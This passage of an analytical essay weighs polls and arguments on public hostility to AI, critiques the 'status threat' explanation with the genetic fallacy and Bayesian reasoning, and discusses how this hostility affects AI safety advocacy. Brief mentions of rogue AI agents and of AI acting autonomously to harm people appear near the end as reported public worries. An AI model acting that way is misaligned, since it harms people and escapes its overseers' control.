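In June 2026, Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). It found that 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, and 42% were deliberately limiting their use of it. The most common reason for limiting it was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for their current way of working (22%).

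Wounded pride could explain the second reason. A solicitor who says she prefers to draft her own letters may be protecting her sense of being good at it, though she may also just like her routine. Status is harder to connect to the first reason, or to the feeling that AI is unavoidable. A search engine that puts an AI answer at the top of the page shows it to roofers and professors alike, without lowering anyone's opinion of either.

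Generation Z used AI more regularly than older people in this survey, but was also more likely to limit its use. Baby boomers, however, were more likely to choose "angry" and "nervous" to describe their feelings, while younger adults leaned toward "confident" and "excited". This is one of the few comparisons of anger across age groups, and it fits the status-threat explanation badly. Boomers are now about 62 to 80 years old, and many have retired, so AI can't threaten their status at work. Some may resent seeing a lifetime's expertise become ordinary, but others may dislike having to deal with a chatbot to reach their bank. King's College London doesn't say how large the age difference was.

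A setting that turned AI off would help people who object to being forced to use it, but it wouldn't satisfy those who want the technology gone. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that nearly half of Britons would make generative AI disappear if they could do so by clicking their fingers. Only 27% of the youngest group would definitely keep it.

### The companies and their leaders

Most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) puts the share at three in five. YouGov also found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Neither industry has made anyone's skill less impressive, so thinking that a company profits from harm is enough to make people dislike it, even if it doesn't threaten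 their status.

Krugman traces the distrust of AI companies to an older distrust of technology companies, but the evidence is against this explanation. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* found that technology and computer companies were among the five best-regarded sectors in both Britain and the United States, while AI companies ranked much lower. People apparently distinguish AI companies from other technology companies. Social media companies might have scored worse, but AI companies can't have inherited all of their bad reputation from the technology sector as a whole.

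People also distinguish between AI companies. In the United States, seven of ten leading AI brands lost trust over the past year, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained six. The difference looks more like a judgement of the companies or the people who run them than a reaction to products that outdo human skill, as we would expect from Krugman's fifth reason. If people were reacting to the products' skill, they should distrust a company more when its model is better, and Gemini is hardly less of a threat to a copywriter than xAI's chatbot.

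His first reason has less support. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, whose chief executive made the prediction about entry-level jobs, ranked 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible companies. Many of the people who rated it had probably never heard the prediction, but if the public blamed companies for frightening it, Anthropic would be an odd exception.

The same ranking shows a growing division between the parties. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. Between those years, the party in the White House changed and several technology leaders became publicly close to the new president. That would give Democrats a political reason to dislike OpenAI, whatever work they do. Status threat might explain part of a gap, because graduates lean Democratic and are more likely to do work that AI can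 do, but they also leaned Democratic in 2024, when the gap was only one point.

YouGov has also used an AI interviewer to ask people about AI in their own words. Among American respondents, 32% brought up corporate responsibility and trust, including profit motives and a lack of openness, mostly negatively. The British version asked people what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, which invites complaints about companies. Participants had also volunteered to talk to a machine, which the most hostile people probably wouldn't do.

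People can resent the very rich for taking an unfair share of AI's gains without having lost anyone's respect themselves. "It's for those people up there. It's not for us", says a former teacher from Lancashire in *UK AI Compass*, a website about British opinion on AI. She is describing a hierarchy, but she doesn't say that AI has moved her down it. In Sarkar's account, professionals are angry at people below them who are catching up, whereas she is annoyed with people above her who are getting further ahead.

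### Reasons that come after the feeling

A defender of the status-threat explanation can use Inzlicht's idea that people feel first and look for reasons afterwards, and add that the feeling comes from losing status. For example, a copywriter whose colleagues no longer ask her to polish their drafts might sincerely object to the water that data centres use, but be just as angry about AI if they used none.

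There are surely people like her, and a poll of people's reasons will misclassify them. But most people with these grievances don't resemble her. They include daily users of AI who don't want a data centre nearby, pensioners, and members of the public who think illustrators deserve credit. Explaining all their grievances by status would require identifying some other loss of standing for each of them, which nobody has done.

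The reply is more convincing as an explanation of how angry people are. Most British adults object to the use of personal data without consent, but there is no evidence that most of them are furious about it. Threatened status could explain why a minority is much angrier than the rest, but so could having been personally wronged. An artist who finds her own paintings in a training set has both a stronger grievance and more status to lose than her neighbour, so her greater anger fits both explanations.

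In Scientific American, a researcher described three experiments, with 100 participants each, on whether knowledge about AI affects how people judge AI-generated art. Participants rated, for example, how acceptable it was to earn money or prestige from such images. The researcher concluded that people don't yet have a "knee-jerk reaction" to AI art and learn their moral resistance over time. If that is right, people don't always feel hostile to AI before they have reasons to object to it. But they may learn that their friends disapprove of AI art just as easily as they learn how companies collect training data, and only learning about the data would give them a reason to object.

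### Whether a remedy reduces hostility

The copywriter's case suggests that remedying a grievance is a better test of whether it causes hostility than asking people for their reasons. If a company licenses and pays for the work it trains on, people who were hostile because of unpaid use should become less hostile, while people who cited it only as a justification should stay angry and raise a different objection. No published study seems to have measured whether licensing or payment reduces hostility to AI.

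The closest evidence comes from a series of experiments described in Emory University's *AI Art*. David Schweidel and colleagues showed consumers AI-generated images in the styles of particular artists, some on T-shirts or as wall art. People valued an image more when they understood that the artist would receive money for it. They also preferred paying the artist for each use to paying a flat fee for including the work in the training data. Schweidel said he was "a bit surprised" that people would pay more for this.

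These consumers had no artistic reputation at stake, so their preference supports the view that people care about fair treatment for its own sake. But the experiments measured what people would pay, and someone can prefer the fairer of two T-shirts without being angry about the other one. People who refuse to buy AI images at any price may also have been the least likely to respond to the offer.

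Interviews with artists suggest that obtaining consent would only partly resolve their objections. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, one participant called a model trained on a "consensual dataset" more ethical than one trained on stolen data. The participant compared the first to using a template that its maker had offered to everyone, and the second to tracing another artist's drawing. Others didn't think consent would settle their objections. One said an opt-out wouldn't help because the developers couldn't be trusted to respect it.

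Distrust of AI companies would make it hard to interpret a remedy's failure to reduce hostility. An artist might stay angry after a company announces a licensing scheme because consent was never her concern, or because she doesn't believe the announcement. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to use a scheme that artists are likely to trust, perhaps one that their union runs, and check that the artists do trust it.

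A successful remedy could mislead us too. A payment is also a form of recognition. An artist who receives a royalty each time someone uses her style has evidence that people still want what she does, and it may be this, rather than the money or the fairness, that calms her. To separate these effects, a licensing body could introduce its scheme in stages and choose at random what each artist receives first:

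- a request for permission, with no money and no public credit;
- an anonymous payment;
- public credit, with no money;
- nothing until later.

Researchers would then measure how willing the artists were to insult or penalise people who use the licensed model. If permission alone reduced hostility, the artists would have meant what they said about consent. If the anonymous payment reduced it, that would point to material interest or fairness, and if credit alone did, that would be good evidence for status threat.

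New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres, so pollsters could do something similar without an experiment by comparing how attitudes change there and in similar states that are still building. If residents became less hostile to AI companies as well as less worried about their water, the data centres would have been a cause of the hostility. If they worried less about water but stayed just as hostile to the companies, the cause would have to be something else.

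## Whether a person's motive counts against their argument

The status-threat explanation can also serve as a reply to AI's critics. Suppose an illustrator says that companies should have asked before training image generators on her drawings, and a man who likes AI art answers that she just can't bear to be ordinary. He hasn't said anything about consent, but he expects everyone listening to take her objection less seriously. With the unstated steps filled in, his inference is:

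- She is afraid of losing status to AI.
- She objects because of this fear.
- People who object out of fear aren't responding to evidence.
- If someone isn't responding to evidence, others can set her objection aside.

The man can't safely assume that she is afraid, since most of the employees Reich and colleagues surveyed did not expect AI to cost them status. Even if she is afraid, that may not be why she objects. She may have complained just as loudly in 2015, when a T-shirt company printed one of her drawings without asking. Fear can also make people pay more attention to evidence. A tenant who fears eviction probably reads the lease more carefully than her landlord does. But even if the man is right about all of this, he can't set her objection aside, because she could be right about consent whatever made her think about it.

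### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of judging a belief only by its origin. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Its example is the argument that smoking bans are bad because Nazi Germany had one. This is a poor argument because we would have plenty of evidence that smoking is harmful even if the Nazi party had never existed.

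How someone came to hold a belief can be evidence that it is true, as Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*. If someone with good eyesight believes that the cat is on the mat because she is looking at it in daylight, she is probably right. It is much harder to show from a belief's origin that it is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is unreliable on yes-or-no questions but still right half the time. To conclude that a belief is probably false, we would need to know that its source is "anti-reliable", Klement's term for a source that produces more false beliefs than true ones. One of his few examples is teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. Nobody has shown that fear of losing status is anti-reliable.

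In a 1940s essay that now appears in *God in the Dock*, the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how they came to make the mistake. Its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, was five when he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realised that he could dismiss any argument this way and would never need to refute anybody.

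Lewis was writing about Freudians, who traced beliefs to hidden complexes, and Marxists, who traced them to class interests. He asked whether all thoughts are "tainted at the source" or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought false. If all thoughts are tainted and the taint makes them false, then Freudianism and Marxism are false too. If the taint doesn't make a thought false, it is no objection to anybody's beliefs. And if only some are tainted, we need a way to tell which. We can't tell by whether a person wants to believe something, because some of the things people want to believe are true.

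Lewis gave the example of a man who believes, after doing his accounts, that he has a large balance at the bank. Studying his psychology won't show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to check the arithmetic first, and if it is wrong, the man's wishes may help to explain the error. Inzlicht follows this order when he calls AI opponents' reasons rationalizations after those reasons have failed under scrutiny. Turing does too, since he pointed out that the objection contained no argument before he offered consolation. The man who likes AI art doesn't follow this order, because he has not checked anything first.

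### When a motive does matter

The bank example works because anyone can check the accounts. If the man wants to borrow money and won't show his statements, a lender has only his word and would be foolish to ignore how badly he needs the loan. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, asks what could make a belief reliable if not its causes. For example, people who can't work out the best chess move themselves trust the computer Deep Blue because they know how it searches for moves.

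Samuel Johnson, paraphrasing the chemist Robert Boyle, compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard when a child shoots it. Futility Closet's *Making Cases* (2018) reprints the comparison. The illustrator can offer either testimony or argument.

Suppose she predicts that AI art will fail, meaning that within five years most clients will have gone back to human illustrators. She gives no reasons. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance of this should now revise his estimate according to how much likelier she is to make the prediction if it is true than if it is false:

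$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{she predicts failure, if AI art will fail})}{P(\text{she predicts failure, if it will succeed})}$$

The percentages in the table are invented to illustrate a case in which a well-informed person with no stake in AI art usually gets such questions right, while a threatened illustrator predicts failure most of the time, regardless of the outcome.

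| Who predicts failure | Chance of predicting it if AI art will fail | Chance of predicting it if AI art will succeed | Listener's new estimate that it will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed person with no stake | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Threatened illustrator | 96% | 80% | 34% |

Her motive makes her prediction that AI art will fail nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the opposite more likely. The listener's estimate that it will fail still rises slightly, from 30% to 34%. If she reluctantly predicted that AI art would succeed, her motive would make her more believable. The estimate would then drop to 8%, compared with 10% if the person with no stake had said the same. In practice, her knowledge of the trade also counts in her favour, and she may know before anyone else that clients are coming back.

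People do discount claims because of the claimant's motive, perhaps too much. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American students a series of invented or unfamiliar scientific claims, some followed by a criticism. Criticism of the research itself, for example that it had no control group, lowered students' attitudes toward the claim by an average of 0.63 points on a six-point scale. A conflict of interest, such as the scientist being paid as a consultant by the company whose product he had praised, lowered them by 0.59. The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance. A reputation for sloppiness lowered attitudes by only 0.15.

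The students couldn't check the claims, so they were right to care who was paying the scientist. But a missing control group is a flaw in the research, while a consultant's fee is only a reason to suspect one. If audiences treat the two alike, a debater can hurt an argument's credibility as much by naming a motive as by finding a mistake, with far less work. Barnes and colleagues tested financial interests, though, and a claim that someone fears for her status might sway an audience less.

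The same illustrator's argument about consent, by contrast, doesn't depend on her motive. It would be just as good if a judge with no interest in drawing made it. She argues that a company copied her drawings to train a model it now sells, that it could have asked her and didn't, and that it is wrong to profit from someone's work without asking when asking is possible. The company's records would show whether it used her drawings. A critic might dispute the principle by pointing out that young artists learn by copying other people's pictures without permission. She might reply that a student doesn't quickly sell thousands of copies of what he has learned.

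Arguments often contain some testimony. If the illustrator says that she never signed a contract allowing the company to use her work, her motive is a reason to ask for the contract, but once someone has read it, her motive no longer matters. She may also have left out facts that don't suit her. A listener who suspects a motive therefore has good reason to look for missing facts, but he has to find them rather than just call her afraid.

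Klement describes another case in which naming a motive is fair. Suppose someone argues that because so many people feel AI art is wrong, they must be noticing something wrong with it. This argument relies on a claim about where the feeling came from, so a critic can answer it by giving a better explanation, such as status threat. If the critic is right, the argument fails, although AI art may still be wrong for some other reason. But the critic would also have to explain why many people with no artistic reputation to lose share the feeling.

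### The motives of enthusiasts

People who like AI have motives too. In *AI optimism is a class privilege* (2025), the web developer Josh Collinsworth says he was puzzled that colleagues he admired were so enthusiastic about a technology whose harms alarmed him. He concluded that they expect AI to benefit them and not to harm them. In his view, an optimist must feel safe from layoffs, and so is probably a senior employee or a manager rather than a junior or an illustrator. Optimists must also believe, he says, that nobody will build a polluting data centre near their homes or use AI to make pornographic fakes of their daughters.

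These motives mostly concern income and safety, but examples involving status are easy to find. A manager who never learned to draw now gets compliments on his pictures, and the first person in an office to master a chatbot becomes the person colleagues consult. If the illustrator's fear counts against her objection to AI, the pleasure these people take in their new status should count against their enthusiasm for it.

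Collinsworth's claim has some support as a description of who is optimistic, since richer Americans are more hopeful about AI than poorer ones. But people in richer countries are less hopeful than people in poorer ones. Many of the workers in Jacobs' survey who expected AI to replace them were also hopeful, so feeling safe may make optimism easier but isn't required for it.

Besides questioning enthusiasts' motives, Collinsworth argues that AI helps swindlers imitate people's voices and amplifies racism in the justice system. Readers can check these claims without knowing how rich any enthusiast is. He discloses that he is privileged and uses AI, for example to complete code and to compensate for his colour vision, but this doesn't weaken his argument. His complaint that optimists ignore AI's harms to others is fair when they have done so, because it concerns a gap in their reasoning. It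 doesn't answer an optimist who has considered those harms and still thinks the benefits are larger.

He is less careful about enthusiasts who point out that AI helps disabled people. He agrees, and says he benefits in this way himself, but he calls the point in most cases "a bad-faith attempt" to justify AI's other harms. Even if he is right about most people who raise it, their motives don't change how much a blind woman benefits from using AI to find out what is in a photograph.

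Lewis called Bulverism "a truly democratic game" because everyone can play it. Capitalists dismiss Communists' economics by explaining why they want Communism, Communists do the same to capitalists, and nobody learns any economics. Similarly, suppose in the earlier example that an executive who sells an image generator predicts that AI art will succeed, and is as biased toward predicting success as the illustrator is toward predicting failure. A listener who hears both predictions ends up back at the original estimate of 30%. If the executive has more at stake, his prediction should count for less than the illustrator's, but the listener's estimate still hardly moves. The listener would learn more by asking some clients whom they plan to hire. People likewise learn little about the risk of an AI catastrophe by imputing motives to those who warn of it.

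### What would count against the explanation

Sarkar thinks that people who shame AI users may be unaware of their class anxiety. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because someone who denies being anxious could be unaware of it. Lewis made fun of this problem in another essay in the same book. He imagines a Freudian tracing Lewis's childhood love of stage scenery to curiosity about the female body. When Lewis objects that it doesn't feel like that, the Freudian replies that of course it doesn't, so the objection can't count against his theory.

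If an admission would make it more likely that status threat is behind the illustrator's objection, then a denial must make it less likely. The present estimate has to equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is:

$$P(T) = P(T \mid \text{denies})\,P(\text{denies}) + P(T \mid \text{admits})\,P(\text{admits})$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that status threat drives a critic's objection to AI. He also thinks that 90% of critics whose objections come from status threat would deny it, as would 98% of other critics. His estimate should rise to 77% if she admits it and fall to 38% if she denies it. Her denial is therefore weak evidence against the explanation, and he can't count it as evidence in favour.

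Experiments on personal conflicts support treating denials as weak evidence. In *I AM Being Fair*, researchers led participants to favour a person they liked, but the participants reported that liking had not influenced them. Participants failed to correct for the bias even when the researchers explained it and asked them to. An illustrator who denies caring about status may therefore be sincere but mistaken, though the man accusing her knows his own motives no better than she knows hers.

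How people behave is a better test of the status-threat explanation than what they admit about their motives. The explanation would be weakened if, among people whose incomes were equally at risk, those with a lot of standing to lose were no angrier than those with little. It would also be weakened if angry people stayed just as angry after good news about their standing, or if people who gained standing from AI were as hostile as those who lost it. The strong version, which includes premise 4, would fail if money or principle explained more of the anger than status did. The weak version, in which status plays some part in some people's hostility, is almost impossible to refute, because one illustrator who is hostile partly over lost status is enough to make it true.

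Some of the survey evidence looks unfavourable to the status-threat explanation, but a defender can explain it away. Perhaps the directors in Reich and colleagues' survey felt safe because of their authority, the status-driven workers in Jacobs' survey expected to win respect elsewhere, and angry older Britons resent what AI has done to their expertise. Each of these is plausible, but if a defender can find a hidden loss of status wherever people are angry and a hidden source of security wherever they are calm, no survey could count against the explanation.

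A defender can avoid this by turning each excuse into a prediction. If authority protects directors, those whose departments shrink because of AI should become angrier than those who keep their staff, even if both groups are paid the same. If status-driven workers are calm because they expect respect elsewhere, they should become angrier when they look for it and don't find it. Researchers would also have to decide how to measure standing, and whose is at risk, before they look at anyone's anger.

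### Telling people that they fear for their status

In *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), the psychologists Kennedy and Pronin report that people tend to see those who disagree with them as biased, and that this perception helps explain why they treat their opponents aggressively. When the experimenters prompted participants to see an adversary as biased, the participants responded with more conflict, which in turn made them look more biased and less worthy of cooperation. Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral".

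A man who decides that the illustrator is only protecting her status may therefore become more hostile, and she may then conclude that he is the biased one. Feeling threatened may make this worse. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) found that American Republicans and Democrats who perceived more threat rated the other party more negatively, but rated their own party no differently. This was only an association, though, and neither project concerned AI. To test the effect of the remark, researchers would have to answer artists' arguments with either a counterargument or a comment about their status, and compare the artists' responses.

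There is a simpler reason to expect the remark to anger the illustrator. Telling her in front of others that she is only afraid of being ordinary implies that her opinion isn't worth answering, which lowers her standing. If premise 3 is true and perceived loss of standing produces anger, the remark should make her angry even if she had been calm about AI. The man may then take her anger as proof that he was right, although most people would be angry if a stranger said this to them.

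## How public hostility affects the reception of AI safety arguments

People who make AI safety arguments claim that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its development needs limits or safeguards. When they argue this in public, their audiences now often dislike AI already, though usually for other reasons. This hostility could help them, because people who want AI restrained over jobs or electricity bills may welcome another reason. It could also hurt them, because some critics think AI is a useless fad and are therefore unlikely to believe it could cause catastrophic harm.

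### What the public thinks of catastrophic risk

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. It found that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. The poll may have caught people at an unusually worried moment, because Dario Amodei had just called on AI companies to slow down together and a researcher had just quit Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". People can also be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to, which may be why so many chose that answer.

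A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September similarly found that 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned.

Few voters treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. While 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

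That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly a third of the 6%. This third is very approximate because of rounding, but it suggests that most voters who prioritize AI are worried about something other than extinction. The title's "don't care" is a bit too strong for those who expect extinction but don't prioritize AI. A voter may dread extinction but put the cost of living first because she thinks politicians can do something about it. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives.

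The share of people who want to stop AI depends on which other answers a poll offers. When the Politico poll asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a slower pace. Even more people support safety rules, and 86% favour making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.

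### Perceived risk and distrust

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to study what distinguishes people who want to slow or ban AI from people who don't. Respondents rated their agreement with statements in favour of slowing AI, such as "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development", and with bans on three things: AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging answers to four questions, one about extinction and the others about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations.

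| One standard deviation more of | Change in support for slowing AI | Change in support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |

The changes are measured in standard deviations. The trust figures come from a model that leaves out perceived risk. When Bullock and colleagues added it, most of those figures shrank, and the link between distrust of companies and support for bans disappeared. Perceived risk therefore matters most. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk is associated with about one more point of support for bans on the survey's seven-point scale.

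This does not prove that safety arguments persuade people to support bans, because the measure of risk is too broad. An illustrator who had lost commissions could agree that AI "may be harmful to me personally" without ever having thought about extinction. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI was likely to cause extinction (3.86, where 4 is neutral) but leaned toward banning AI smarter than humans (4.66). Many of them must have had some other reason to want a ban.

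The measure of distrust partly measures belief in a safety argument. One of its three questions was whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Someone who admires OpenAI but thinks nobody can control a superhuman machine would score as distrusting the industry.

This may help to explain why Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, got a different result. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that those who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, while trust in technology firms made no reliable difference. Their question was also much milder, since people who trust a company can easily accept that it needs rules.

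Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. The regulations varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. Those who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, preferred safety most strongly.

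Support for regulation did not differ reliably by occupation, and highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. If status threat were driving the demand for limits on AI, these people should have been among its strongest supporters. But neither question measured anger, and the regulations concerned workplaces, policing and war rather than human survival.

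### Where dislike of AI and belief in its dangers come apart

People who dislike AI also tend to believe it is dangerous. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, perceived risk correlated at −0.43 with trust in AI and −0.39 with trust in AI companies. These correlations are moderate, so many people could hold one attitude without the other.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. At least 20% must therefore fear for humanity without expecting AI to make their own lives worse. The 53% had barely changed since March, despite reports of rogue AI agents and warnings from executives in the months between. Those warnings may have made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they don't seem to have made them more negative about AI in their daily lives.

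Some people dislike AI but have little interest in the dangers that safety researchers stress. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. An argument that AI will help terrorists build a virus should have a larger audience than an argument that AI will escape our control. Still, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News, so the second argument also has a sizable audience.

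Distrust can also make people more or less receptive to a warning. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought those leaders sincerely believed their warnings. If the two polls reached similar people, at least about a quarter of adults distrust the leaders but think their warnings are sincere. These people might conclude that the companies are reckless and even admit it. Others might distrust the companies so much that they assume the warnings are false.

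Status threat could make people less receptive to safety arguments. A copywriter who hates the idea that a machine could write as well as she does may comfort herself by believing it only produces slop, much as Turing's "heads in the sand" objectors took comfort in believing machines could never think. But the safety argument depends on AI becoming extremely capable, so to accept it she would have to give up that comfort. If status threat often works this way, some of the angriest critics of AI should be among the least worried about catastrophe. A survey could test this by asking each person how angry they are about AI, how capable they expect it to become and how dangerous they think it is.

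### The dispute over using the anger

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a moral backlash against AI would probably slow its development. If the public came to see building superhuman AI as recklessly endangering everyone, the work could become shameful without any new law, as other once-accepted behaviour has. Talented people would then be less willing to do it, and investors less willing to fund it. Miller thought this informal pressure had been overlooked by the many people worried about catastrophe who believed that companies and governments had too strong an incentive to race ahead for any regulation to stop them.

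Miller expected unemployment to add to the backlash, and he didn't think a basic income would calm people who had lost status and self-respect along with their jobs. Jacobs' survey doesn't fit that part of his argument very well, since its status-driven workers would have quit for less money than anyone else. But his main argument depends only on anger being widespread, whatever the cause.

People who agree with Miller can add that allies don't need to share reasons. A pause on data-centre permits slows construction whether protesters are worried about their well water or about human extinction. Safety advocates are also few, and a movement that required everyone to oppose AI for the same reason would stay small. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a growing coalition of labour unions, social conservatives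 alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists, and people who want to let states make their own AI laws. Most of these groups have more members or more political experience than any group worried about superintelligence.

One argument against using public anger to promote AI safety is that it harms relations between people who need to cooperate. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes enmity from conflict. People in conflict can still look for a solution that suits both sides, while enemies generally stop looking. The more two groups expect to have to destroy each other, the more likely they are to try, and the essay argues that with powerful AI such a fight could end in catastrophe. Its main example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky warned Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, that AI executives would discard him "like used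 toilet paper" if they could.

Several readers disagreed. One replied that enmity is often one-sided, and that a group under attack does worse if nobody tells it so. Another pointed out that officials plan on the assumption that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic can work together like ordinary business rivals. If the two men get on much worse than that, keeping quiet to avoid bad feeling would leave the officials with bad plans. A third said that if safety advocates can't bring themselves to call people enemies for risking everyone's lives, nobody will believe they are that worried.

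This last reply seems to me to conflate saying that someone is doing something terrible with saying that he is the kind of person who does terrible things, a distinction another reader drew. An advocate can call a training run reckless and demand that a government stop it without calling the engineers evil. This matters because the engineers are among the people she most needs to persuade. Some readers worried that calling researchers evil makes them less willing to listen, or leads them to decide that they may as well behave badly.

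Weak arguments are a separate problem from enmity. Suppose a biologist who fears that AI will help someone cause a pandemic attends a rally where the main speaker greatly exaggerates how much water chatbots use. They agree that AI development should slow down, and correcting him would annoy her allies. But if she repeats his figure and a journalist shows that it's wrong, her audience has a reason to doubt what she says about pandemics, which they can't check as easily. She may also not want to encourage reflexive opposition because she thinks it has done damage before, for instance by blocking housing and nuclear power.

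She shouldn't use arguments she believes are false, but she doesn't have to correct every ally in public, and some of their complaints will be good ones. Fears about scams, unemployment and cheating in schools don't depend on bad arithmetic, and she can honestly support them even if she thinks pandemics matter more.

An alliance between safety advocates and people with other grievances against AI may fall apart if companies remedy those grievances. A company could pay artists, cool its data centres without fresh water and share its profits with the surrounding towns while building more dangerous models. The artists and neighbours would then have what they asked for, and safety advocates would lose most of their allies. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to ask their allies early on to support specific safety measures, such as independent testing, instead of counting on a general dislike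 of AI.

### What has happened since Miller's forecast

Miller was right that a backlash would come, but it is less clear that it has slowed AI development. Landymore reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea. This may not be the effect Miller predicted, because these leaders gave the danger of the technology as their reason, and their calls do not show that development has slowed. Altman's endorsement of a rival's proposal also suggests that their enmity does not rule out cooperation, at least in words.

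The American government has not given in to public opinion. President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, according to the Associated Press. For stigma to slow AI worldwide, it would have to spread to China as well. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese participants were the only ones who didn't reliably prefer safety to innovation.

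Miller's argument holds up better among Washington policymakers below the president. Sun says that when she visited in February 2026, policymakers dismissed AI as "stochastic parrots", a phrase for programs that repeat patterns without understanding. By her March visit, they were scrambling for ideas because their constituents were worried. Sun also attributes some of the change to the government having just learned what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. We can't tell how much of the change was due to angry voters and how much to the model.

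The backlash has also brought violence. Sun's examples include a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house and shots fired at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre. Attacks like these could discredit peaceful critics, including those who aren't angry. Sun compares the present with the automation of factories in the twentieth century, when union leaders could bargain over new machines and win higher wages in return. Most office workers have no union, and she thinks people boo and protest because they feel they have no other way to influence what happens.

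Some people who replied to Miller warned that AI could become a partisan issue, which would make a broad movement to slow it down much harder. So far this has happened only partly. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap was wider on policy, where 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured a pause. The pollster quoted in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) called opposition to data centres "a short-term win" for politicians, but said attitudes toward regulation "remain fluid".

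### Campaigning on job loss

An experiment suggests that warnings about job loss may make people less willing to do anything about AI, even though job loss seems an obvious subject for a campaign to slow AI because it worries far more people than superintelligence does. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for political views and other characteristics.

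Pessimistic people may both expect AI to eliminate jobs and distrust democracy, without one belief causing the other. To test for a causal effect, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs ran an experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States, using nationally representative samples. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaces more jobs than it creates or creates more than it replaces. Those who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future developments in AI.

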